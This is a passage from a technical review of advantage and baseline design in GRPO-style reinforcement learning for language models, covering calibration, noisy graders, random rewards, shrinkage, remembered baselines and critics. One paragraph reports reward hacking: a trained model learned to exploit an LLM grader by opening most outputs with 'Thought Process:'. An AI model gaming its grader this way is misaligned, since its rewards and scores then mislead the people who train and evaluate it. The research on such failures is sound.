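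SignBalance beat GRPO on multiple-choice tests but lost three points on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training data. Wang and colleagues see this pattern as evidence for their theory. But the multiple-choice questions appeared only in testing, so any guesses GRPO reinforced came from MATH problems, where guessing rarely works. GRPO scored lower on AQuA than the untrained model, so SignBalance may have only damaged existing skills less. DAPO came within 0.34 points of SignBalance even though it keeps GRPO's large advantages for rare successes.

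With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.78 on a harder set of benchmarks, against 42.80 for GRPO. For each small-model run, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest average on the test benchmarks, which may have inflated the scores. But SignBalance's lead on three multiple-choice tests lasted through most of training, so the choice of checkpoint alone doesn't explain that lead.

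SignBalance was also used to train a 7-billion-parameter search agent that could make up to four searches per question. An agent may reach the right answer after redundant or useless searches, and GRPO rewards those searches too. SignBalance averaged 37.80 on six question-answering datasets, compared with 36.00 for the earlier system Search-R1 and 36.44 for StepSearch. StepSearch also rewards individual steps, so the comparison with it does not isolate the effect of the advantage formula.

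### Forecasts of uncertain events

In forecasting, the whole group shares one chance event, but the event does not affect every completion equally. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to give the probability that an experiment would have a positive result. Each prompt has one recorded outcome, and the trainer scores every forecast in the group against it. The reward for a forecast f is log f if the result was positive and log(1 − f) if it was not. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

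Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Advantage of 0.9, also divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The overconfident forecast of 0.9 often scores slightly higher than the forecast of 0.7, but on rare occasions it scores much lower. Subtracting the mean preserves the size of these differences, so the average advantage correctly favours 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the differences all the same size, so all that matters is how often each forecast scores higher. The forecast of 0.9 then gets a positive average advantage, and the model moves towards overconfidence.

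For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive the approximate average advantage of a forecast f under GRPO:

p₁ · (log f − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p₁) · (log(1 − f) − μ₀)/σ₀

Here p₁ is the true probability of the event. Rewards within a group have average μ₁ and typical standard deviation σ₁ when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ when it does not. The correct advantage has the same form but without dividing by σ₁ and σ₀. As forecasts concentrate above 0.5, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, so GRPO shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. This makes the model more confident, which worsens the distortion.

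The leave-one-out baseline avoids this problem because, once the outcome is fixed, the other forecasts' rewards do not depend on the forecast being evaluated. Subtracting the ordinary group mean also avoids it, since the resulting advantage differs only by a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts when rewards are right-or-wrong, but here it changes which forecast is best for a single prompt.

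Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a minimal model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. They then used results from a large CRISPR experiment to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a specified pattern of gene expression in cells. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies.

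| Method | Calibration error, artificial | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the artificial questions, training with GRPO produced forecasts of 1%, the lowest allowed, whenever the true probability was below 50%, and 99%, the highest allowed, whenever it was above. Accuracy scores don't show this failure because they measure only whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%. GRPO's forecasts were also worse at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, because they bunched at the extremes.

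Removing the division fixed the problem in both experiments, which is stronger evidence against the division than most comparisons on mathematics provide. Clipping did not affect calibration on the artificial questions, even with very tight limits. The CRISPR comparison may exaggerate GRPO's error somewhat, because Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint where the other methods performed best, and GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier.

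### Noisy graders and outlier scores

A grader that makes random mistakes adds separate luck to each reward. Suppose it passes a fraction a of incorrect completions and rejects a fraction b of correct ones. An incorrect completion then has an average reward of a and a correct one 1 − b. Subtracting the group mean removes the common amount a, which leaves a difference of

J = 1 − a − b

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that this factor, J, scales the learning signal. A grader that passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has J = 0.7, so the expected update is 70% of its normal size before any division by the standard deviation. The expected update keeps the same direction as long as J is positive. In practice, random errors mostly slow learning, but they can lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

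The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed across groups. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of a clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Unanimous groups may explain the difference. A group whose rewards are all the same causes no update, and reversing all of them leaves it unanimous. But if each reward has a 10% chance of reversal, a group of eight wrong answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one that is marked correct, which GRPO then usually reinforces.

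Grader errors that the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones. In one case, a language model acting as grader tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Completions that use such a trick score higher than the rest of their group until every completion uses it. The advantages are then zero, so the rewards no longer push the model toward or away from the trick.

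When a reward model's scores have no fixed limits, one extreme score can distort a whole group. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the third has an advantage of 0.5 before division. If the reward model gives the best answer 30 instead of 4, the group mean rises from 2.5 to 9 and the third answer's advantage becomes −6. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces scores with ranks, which gives these answers rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in both cases. This improved results in most areas of a writing benchmark with two reward models. But ranks discard useful information, because a tiny difference in quality counts as much as a large one.

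### Random rewards

A grader that marks half the wrong answers correct and half the right answers incorrect has J = 0, so its rewards contain no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this case by randomly rewarding each completion with 1 or 0. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Training with real rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

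The reward itself cannot explain this gain, because every completion has the same expected reward. Its expected advantage is therefore zero, and the plain policy gradient does not favour any answer. Shao and colleagues point out that even if most of the rewarded answers were correct, most of the penalised answers would be correct too, so this cannot explain the gain either. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the imperfect rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

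Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Random-reward training raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half the observed gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

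Shao and colleagues attributed the habit's spread to clipping, whose usual upper limit is 1.2 times a token's previous probability. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, while a token with probability 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. Random upward pushes therefore have more room to strengthen common behaviour than rare behaviour. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three different ways, the gain did not appear within 650 steps, although other unclipped runs improved or got worse by chance. The first version of their paper offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism open, but the abstract of the revised version of February 2026 presents it as the explanation.

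Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and performance sometimes fell with clipping and often improved without it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their training runs are better evidence than this ratio, because with random rewards the unclipped part averages out to zero, and small updates in a consistent direction can outweigh larger random ones.

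Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If c of G completions are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage of c(G − c)/G before division by the group's standard deviation. Random rewards lose this amount on average. The loss is 4 when eight of 16 completions are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only two are. The calculation may help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve, because losing less of a useful signal does not produce a gain.

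Their experiments do show gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, when trained further without clipping, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks, even though it almost never used code.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was zero. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved its performance, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

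Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, so part of the apparent gain was recovery from a poor starting format. Contamination and formatting together account for much of the Qwen result, but they don't explain why the model changes when the rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved, noting that the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

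These results make small differences between advantage formulas harder to interpret. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a popular benchmark by 21 points, while the reported gains from many corrections to GRPO are only one to three points. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers compare their results with a random-reward run, test more than one model family, and use benchmarks newer than the model.

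## The view that the group is the wrong reference

GRPO estimates a prompt's success rate from a few new completions and then discards the estimate. Critics point out that a trainer usually has other evidence, such as earlier attempts at the same prompt and the results of other prompts in the batch. A baseline that uses this evidence can be more accurate than the mean of one small group.

Suppose a model has solved a prompt in 10% of past attempts and now fails all eight new ones. The group mean is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from these attempts. With the past success rate of 0.1 as the baseline, each failure gets an advantage of −0.1. If one of the eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been 0.9 and that of each failure −0.1, compared with 0.875 and −0.125 under the group mean.

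These extra penalties make updates steadier than a leave-one-out baseline does, but not larger on average, since the average update is ∇p with either baseline. If the remembered rate is exactly right, the variance of the advantage is 0.09, compared with 0.103 for a leave-one-out group of eight. More importantly, a remembered baseline works with a single completion per prompt, so the same budget can cover many more prompts.

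### Shrinking the group mean towards the batch average

The most modest change keeps the groups but mixes each group's mean with the average of the other prompts. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Shrinking the Variance*, take the idea from Charles Stein's discovery in the 1950s that, when estimating three or more averages at once, pulling them all towards a common value can reduce the total error. Their baseline for a completion is

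b = (1 − λ) · (leave-one-out group mean) + λ · (average of the other prompts' group means)

In a large batch, the best value of λ is

λ = v/(v + s)

where v is the average squared error of the leave-one-out means and s is the variance of success rates between prompts. Noisy group means call for more shrinkage, and large differences in difficulty call for less.

Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.25 and half 0.75, with four completions each. Then v = 0.1875/3 = 0.0625 and s is also 0.0625, so λ = 0.5. This halves the baseline's average squared error to 0.031. But the variance of the advantage falls only from 0.25 to 0.219, because most of it comes from randomness in the completion's own reward, which no baseline can remove.

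Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. They measured both errors on a 4-billion-parameter model, using large samples to approximate the true values. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with six baselines, running each five times.

| Completions per prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the baseline's squared error | 39.4% | 25.1% | 13.4% |
| Reduction in the gradient's squared error | 12.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
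| GSM8K accuracy with shrinkage | 55.2% | 57.3% | 58.9% |
| GSM8K accuracy with the best of the other five | 54.8% | 56.5% | 58.3% |

The reductions are relative to the leave-one-out baseline. Shrinkage had the highest average accuracy at every group size, while the runner-up varied. But its leads were smaller than the spread between repeated runs, and they were not largest with two completions, where, in theory, shrinkage should help most.

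Larger models gained more over RLOO, with relative improvements of 2.3% to 5.5% on mathematics and 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles. In another puzzle test, shrinkage added five to six points when the training problems were similar or moderately varied in difficulty, but only three when very easy and very hard problems were mixed.

The simplest form of shrinkage uses the ordinary group mean, so each completion helps set its own baseline. With a fixed λ, this would again only rescale the update, by a factor of about 0.875 for four completions and λ = 0.5. But the trainer must estimate λ from the same rewards, so each completion would also affect how much its own baseline is shrunk, and no constant factor corrects for that. Zeng and colleagues therefore exclude the completion from its group mean, and its whole prompt from both the batch average and the estimate of λ. The resulting baseline is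 wrong on average for any particular prompt (0.375 for the prompts at 0.25), but the expected update is exactly ∇p. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives a similar mixture of leave-one-out averages and proves that the mixture has a lower error than the leave-one-out group mean alone.

Shrinkage also produces an update from unanimous groups. With λ = 0.5 and a batch average of 0.5, four wrong answers each get an advantage of −0.25. The penalty is the same whether the model has never solved the prompt or usually solves it, because the baseline doesn't use past results for that prompt.

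### Remembering each prompt's success rate

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep that history. Their method, SPO, samples one completion per prompt and stores two numbers for each prompt, α and β, which act as fading counts of successes and failures. The estimated success rate is v = α/(α + β). After a reward r of 0 or 1, the counts become

α ← ρα + r  β ← ρβ + (1 − r)

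The factor ρ controls how quickly old results lose weight. It equals 2^(−D/D_half), where D measures how much the model has changed since it last attempted the prompt and D_half is a setting. Xu and Ding keep ρ between 0.875 and 0.96.

With ρ at 0.875, a prompt with an estimated success rate of 0.1 starts with α = 0.8 and β = 7.2. A failure gets an advantage of −0.1 and lowers the estimate to 0.0875. A success gets 0.9 and raises it to 0.2125. The advantage uses the estimate from before the attempt, so the baseline doesn't depend on the completion. SPO then subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation.

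The same update can be written as

v ← v + K · (r − v)

where K is 1/8 in this example. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, has this form too, but calculates K from how uncertain the current estimate is and how noisy the new measurement is. *K-Score* (2026) applies such a filter to rewards in general reinforcement learning, though with a single filter for the stream of returns instead of one per prompt. (The difficulty anchor that Yang and colleagues use in HA-DW is also a running average, but of success over whole batches.)

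When a prompt's success rate is stable, this memory is more accurate than a typical group. A leave-one-out baseline in a group of eight averages seven completions, while the memory's estimate is as precise as an average of 15 new completions at ρ = 0.875 and 49 at ρ = 0.96.

However, the estimate lags behind when the model is improving. Suppose the success rate jumps from 0.1 to 0.3. At ρ = 0.875, each visit to the prompt closes an eighth of the remaining gap, so halving the error takes about five visits. With 16,384 prompts in the training set and 2,048 in each step, five visits take about 40 steps. At a success rate of 0.3, the remembered baseline is less accurate than a leave-one-out baseline from a group of eight if it lags by more than about 0.13.

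A stale baseline only adds noise, and subtracting the batch's average advantage removes any lag that all prompts share, but abrupt changes remain difficult. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a writing task in which the rewarded style changed twice without warning. After each switch, a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards still reflected the old style, and the model recovered more slowly than one trained with a critic.

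Xu and Ding compared SPO with GRPO by training Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Each training step used 2,048 completions, one for each of 2,048 prompts under SPO and eight for each of 256 prompts under GRPO. Across five competition benchmarks, taking the most common of 32 answers gave 63.8% accuracy with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of individual answers was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%, so SPO mainly made the correct answer more likely to be the most common one. During training, 60% to over 80% of GRPO's completions were in groups where every completion received the same reward.

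SPO also differs from GRPO in drawing prompts in proportion to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, which is 0.55 when v is 0.5 and 0.27 when v is 0.05. This gives hard prompts about half the weight of medium ones, whereas GRPO gives them more. In smaller runs, removing the remembered baseline severely reduced accuracy on AIME 2025, so the baseline is clearly important within SPO. Those runs do not show how it compares with a group mean when everything else is equal.

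SPO also needs a starting estimate for each prompt, so Xu and Ding sampled eight completions per prompt before training, as much sampling as a full pass through the data under GRPO. Without this step, training was unstable at first and ended at a lower accuracy. They suggest sharing the estimates between experiments so that the sampling doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

### One completion per prompt without a memory

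Much of the interest in single completions comes from training agents, whose attempts vary greatly in length. A group of eight can't produce advantages until its slowest attempt has finished. In Xu and Ding's simulation, collecting 24 attempts took 486 seconds when the trainer ran six groups of eight and kept the three fastest, but 112 seconds when it ran 48 independent attempts and kept the first 24. The speedup overstates the benefit if the trainer discards the late attempts, because the model would then see too few long tasks.

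Asynchronous systems avoid the waste by putting late attempts into a later batch. The model has changed by then, so these attempts come from an outdated version. Groups make this worse, because attempts that finish early become outdated while the rest of the group is still being generated.

In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the simplest possible baseline for single completions, the average reward of the batch. This brings back prompt-level luck but lets every completion come from a different prompt. To test this trade-off, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two runs with 128 completions per update, changing only the baseline and the number of completions per prompt. One run used 128 prompts once each with the batch mean, and the other used 32 prompts four times each with the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

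Over 30 evaluations on AIME 2024 and 2025, the batch mean was ahead by an average of 0.43 points. In the last seven, the group mean was ahead by 0.22. Both gaps are smaller than the usual change of 0.8 points from one checkpoint to the next, so neither baseline was clearly better.

The choice of training problems made a tie more likely. All 1,460 problems had initial success rates between 20% and 80%. If the rates were spread evenly over that range, the average squared error at the start would be about 0.03 for the batch mean and 0.073 for a leave-one-out mean from four completions. The batch mean would then have been the better baseline at first, before counting the benefit of more prompts. On a set like Big-Math, with many very easy and very hard problems, differences in difficulty between prompts would add more error to the batch mean.

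The batch mean also depends on how the trainer weights long completions. Failed attempts are often longer than successful ones, so if every token in the batch counts equally, the negative advantages outweigh the positive ones. When Hu and colleagues switched a tool-using model to equal token weights, its average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens in about 150 updates, and the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%. Averaging over each completion's tokens before averaging over the batch prevented this. The problem is smaller with a group mean when completions of the same prompt have similar lengths.

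### The return of the critic: GLM-5.2

A critic can estimate the success rate of a prompt it has never seen and revise that estimate as an attempt unfolds. SAO, the critic-based method of Hou and colleagues, samples one attempt per prompt and updates the model as attempts arrive. They report that Z.ai, where two of them did the work as interns, used SAO to train GLM-5.2. Z.ai's announcement, *GLM-5.2* (June 2026), describes a model built for long tasks such as large coding projects, with a context window of a million tokens.

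GLM-5.2's team chose single attempts mainly to avoid the delay and outdated data that groups cause. DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* also attributes the choice to the length of the tasks, which led the team to split attempts into pieces that were hard to average across a group. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and SiliconANGLE report that the company kept the approach for its next model.

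Write V(t) for the critic's prediction at token t. Leaving out discounting, SAO calculates the advantage backwards from the end of the attempt:

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t + 1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + λ · A(t + 1)

Here r(t) is zero until the end, and this λ controls bootstrapping. When λ is 1, the sum reduces to the final reward minus V(t), so the critic is only a baseline. SAO sets λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 × length), so at the first token of a long attempt, the final reward keeps only about half its weight and the critic's later predictions supply the rest. The critic's errors can therefore bias the update, as in PPO.

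An agent's attempt also contains text that the model did not write, such as search results. SAO skips these tokens, so the last token of one action is followed directly by the first token of the next. Hou and colleagues say that this filters out the environment's randomness, but it does so only partly. In the earlier search-agent example, a lucky page raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9, and the query's last token would still get credit for that 0.3 increase.

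The critic needed a good deal of care. Hou and colleagues trained it in advance on a large set of attempts, updated it twice for every update of the model, and froze its attention layers because training them was unstable. They tested these choices on a 30-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems with Python:

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% |
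| GRPO with SAO's clipping rule | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| SAO, one critic update per step | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO, attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Average of each prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8% | 55.3% |

SAO beat GRPO by about four points on both mathematics tests, and by 29.8% to 27.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. But each of the less carefully trained critics fell below GRPO on one of the mathematics tests. Training with the remembered average barely improved the starting model, a much worse result than Xu and Ding's. This version lacked SPO's adjustable forgetting and starting estimates, which may explain part of the difference. None of these runs used GLM-5.2, so they don't show how much the critic contributed to that model.

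*EVPO* (2026) gives a rule for deciding how far to trust a critic. Let P_A be the variance of the critic's errors and P_B the variance of success rates between prompts, which is also the error of a batch mean. The best mixture of the two gives the critic a weight of

P_B/(P_A + P_B)

A trainer can judge the critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that it predicts. Explained variance is positive only if the critic predicts rewards with less error than the batch mean does, and it must be higher still for the critic to beat a group mean. For prompts with success rates of 0.25 and 0.75, at the start of an attempt, a critic needs an explained variance above 0.14 to beat the leave-one-out mean of a group of eight, and a perfect critic would reach only 0.25.

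### The case for keeping groups

A group mean needs no second network, stored history or sampling before training, and it always reflects the current model. A better estimate of p would help little, since a leave-one-out baseline with eight completions already comes close to Zhou and colleagues' oracle.

This is a strong argument against seeking a better baseline for the same completions. It is a weaker argument against training on one completion per prompt, because the oracle comparison holds the number of prompts fixed and leaves out the time spent waiting for slow attempts. It also doesn't cover a critic that scores individual tokens, because the oracle provides only the prompt's overall success rate.

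*Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether a group baseline or a critic works better depends on the task. It compares GRPO with a lightweight version of SAO whose critic was not pretrained. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning problems, and the critic did better on multi-turn agent tasks. The paper's own method uses both, training the model with group-relative advantages while the critic is still learning and then switching to single attempts.

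## Where the views part and what comparative experiments show

Researchers still disagree about whether very easy and very hard prompts deserve extra weight, whether replacing unanimous groups is worth the extra compute, and whether noise in the baseline limits training at the usual group sizes. They cannot settle these questions from formulas alone, because the answers depend on how training on one prompt affects a model's performance on others.

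Algebra has settled several related disputes, at least for right-or-wrong rewards, groups of equal size, and updates without clipping or a KL penalty. Without division by the standard deviation, neither including a response's own reward in the baseline nor the bias of advantages in mixed groups changes the direction of the expected update. Bay and Yearick showed that dividing by each group's standard deviation changes how far a prompt moves the model but not the direction. Replacing unanimous groups with newly drawn prompts does not change the prompts' relative weights.

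With groups of 16, Dr. GRPO's advantages are exactly 15/16 of RLOO's, so two runs that differ only in this respect should perform almost equally well. Wang and colleagues used both methods to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH. Average scores over eight benchmarks were 34.23 for Dr. GRPO, 34.75 for RLOO and 34.24 for ordinary GRPO. The half-point gap between Dr. GRPO and RLOO must come from chance or from other differences in the code, so these scores don't show whether GRPO is better or worse than either.

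### Extra weight for very easy and very hard prompts

The largest comparison is the ScaleRL study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems from the Polaris-53K set, with 48 prompts and 16 completions per prompt in each step. They then fitted a curve to each run's success rate on 1,000 held-out problems:

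success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B measures how steeply the curve rises. Three repeats of the final recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

Khatri and colleagues found similar performance curves over 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours whether they divided advantages by each group's standard deviation, divided them by the batch's, or left them undivided. They chose batch-wide division as "marginally better". When they put per-group division back into the final recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, the performance ceiling changed by less than the margin of error.

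*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, compares the same three options and also finds no significant difference in test performance or answer length.

But both teams had removed many of the prompts on which the options differ. Mistral cut 501,000 well-formed mathematics problems to 38,000, largely by discarding those that earlier models never solved or solved too easily. The final ScaleRL recipe permanently drops any prompt once its success rate reaches 90%. With groups of 16, dividing by each group's standard deviation gives the most extreme prompts only about twice the weight of one of medium difficulty, so it has little effect when few such prompts remain.

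In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a firmer conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard problems, using 128 prompts and eight completions per prompt. After subtracting the group mean, dividing by the batch's standard deviation clearly outperformed dividing by each group's own on six mathematics benchmarks. REINFORCE++ had proposed this combination of group mean and batch standard deviation. Jian Hu, who led that work, also co-authored this paper, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

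Liu and colleagues also found that removing the standard deviation made training on easy problems more stable and more accurate, but made little difference on hard ones. They connect this with the difficulty bias. But the standard deviation they removed was computed across the whole batch, so it scaled all prompts in a step equally. The result points instead to a different effect of batch-wide division, which makes steps larger as the model masters its training problems.

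ScaleRL limits this problem by dropping groups in which every response gets the same reward. If the trainer calculates the batch's standard deviation after dropping them, it can't be below 0.24 with groups of 16 and rewards of 0 and 1. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation can therefore work well in one recipe and badly in another.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a non-Qwen model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, on GSM8K for 80 steps with groups of eight. The experiment compared four variants of GRPO, with two random seeds for each. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Dr. GRPO had the highest average, with 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs, compared with 52.6% for one run of standard GRPO.

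Two runs of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and Hou concludes that the differences between variants are within seed noise. That is fair for Dr. GRPO's lead over GRPO, but the four-point range across all the variants is wider than any gap between seeds. Still, two runs per variant are too few to measure seed noise well.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests the value of extreme prompts in another way, by changing which prompts the model trains on. Its GRPO runs used Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, again with groups of eight. Prompts of medium difficulty helped most, and easy ones gave smaller but steady gains. Prompts that the starting model failed in all eight attempts helped least, and training without them beat training on the full set. Fairly hard prompts were still useful, since accuracy almost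 always rose as the training set grew from prompts solved within two attempts to those solved within four and then eight.

The same study trained models on one prompt at a time, using ten prompts from each level of difficulty. The hard prompts gave the lowest average accuracy and by far the widest spread. Some improved the model, while others left it less accurate than before training. In one harmful case, the rewarded completion for a geometry problem gave the correct answer, 40, without any reasoning. Methods that amplify rare successes, such as MaxRL and DA3PO, would reinforce such a completion even more.

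This evidence is limited because the study changed which prompts the model trained on, not how much each one counted. The hard set must also have included some moderately hard prompts, because a prompt with an 8% success rate fails eight times in a row 51% of the time.

In tests by Khatri and colleagues, dropping mastered prompts raised the performance ceiling, which counts against giving easy prompts extra weight. But dropping them also frees completions for other prompts, and that alone may explain the gain. The improvements reported for MaxRL and DA3PO support giving hard prompts extra weight, while the one-prompt runs count against it.

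A decisive experiment would keep the prompts, completions and baseline the same and change only the weight of each group. It would compare equal weights with weights raised for both very hard and very easy prompts, only for the hard ones, and only for the easy ones. The training set should be as varied as Big-Math, and each weighting should have its own tuned learning rate and at least five seeds. The experiment should estimate each prompt's difficulty from separate completions, so that a medium prompt with an unlucky group isn't counted as hard. Reporting test accuracy by difficulty would show whether gains on hard problems came with losses on easier ones.

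### The price of replacing unanimous groups

A trainer can drop unanimous groups without replacing them and average the update over the mixed groups alone, which requires no extra sampling. This raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' shorter comparison, but in the 16,000-hour runs, putting the unanimous groups back changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

Replacing unanimous groups, as DAPO does, requires more completions. Khatri and colleagues left this step out of their version of DAPO because they consider its effect similar to that of a larger batch. The arithmetic supports them, since an ordinary GRPO step with as many prompts as DAPO draws would contain about the same number of mixed groups, from the same mixture of difficulties. The main difference is that DAPO's dynamic sampling automatically adjusts the number of prompts as the share of unanimous groups changes.

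Whether replacement helps therefore depends largely on whether larger batches help. In the ScaleRL runs, increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, although the smaller batch was ahead at first. This delayed benefit may help explain why DAPO's long run on a 32-billion-parameter model gained eight points from dynamic sampling, while Ellison and colleagues' small models gained less than one.

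Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found no benefit from dynamic sampling. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with groups of eight responses on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step, and accuracy stopped improving after about 75 steps, while it continued to improve in the run without dynamic sampling.

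Lian suggests that dynamic sampling may remove a prompt's correct completions and leave only inferior ones to compare. DAPO's rule discards only whole groups and keeps every group that has both correct and incorrect completions intact, so it does not have this effect. If Lian's code did remove only the correct completions, the experiment tested a different method from DAPO's.

A trainer can also learn from all-wrong and all-correct groups instead of discarding them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) presents AERO, a method that adapts how it samples completions. AERO was more efficient and gave higher accuracy than filtering out zero-advantage completions from 16 per prompt. Adding a Bayesian prior for all-wrong and all-correct groups to ordinary GRPO also improved accuracy and made the gradients about 1.5 times as large.

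Having fewer unanimous groups does not always produce a better model. Mistral's team tried rewarding code by the share of tests it passed instead of requiring it to pass them all. The trainer discarded a third as much data and ran faster, but after 250 steps the 24-billion-parameter model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. *Magistral* suggests that partial credit may have rewarded incorrect solutions.

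On very hard prompts, the lack of mixed groups matters more than the choice of divisor. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the factor by which GRPO's division multiplies advantages in mixed groups of eight. The factor averaged 2.84 on hard prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, so the division favoured the hard prompts by about 17%. The two sets differed mainly in how often they produced a mixed group.

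Changing the prompt can sometimes produce mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, with less compute than extra sampling. Hou's untrained model answered only 0.08% of GSM8K questions correctly with its original instructions, so about 40 of 6,400 groups would have been mixed. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3%. In the runs that followed, between 44% and 72% of completions were in mixed groups at the first step, depending on the seed.

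To test whether replacing unanimous groups is worthwhile, researchers should compare dynamic sampling with ordinary GRPO that generates the same number of completions per step. If the two perform alike, the benefit comes from the larger batch. A third run could keep the unanimous groups and use a prior to learn from them. All three should be tested on both an easy and a hard set of problems. They should also run on fully occupied hardware, because idle processors can make extra sampling appear to add no time.

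### Noise in the baseline

Estimating p doubles the variance of a leave-one-out advantage with two completions, but adds only 14% with eight. Supporters of the group mean think a better baseline would gain little, while those who favour shrinkage, memory or a critic think it would still help.

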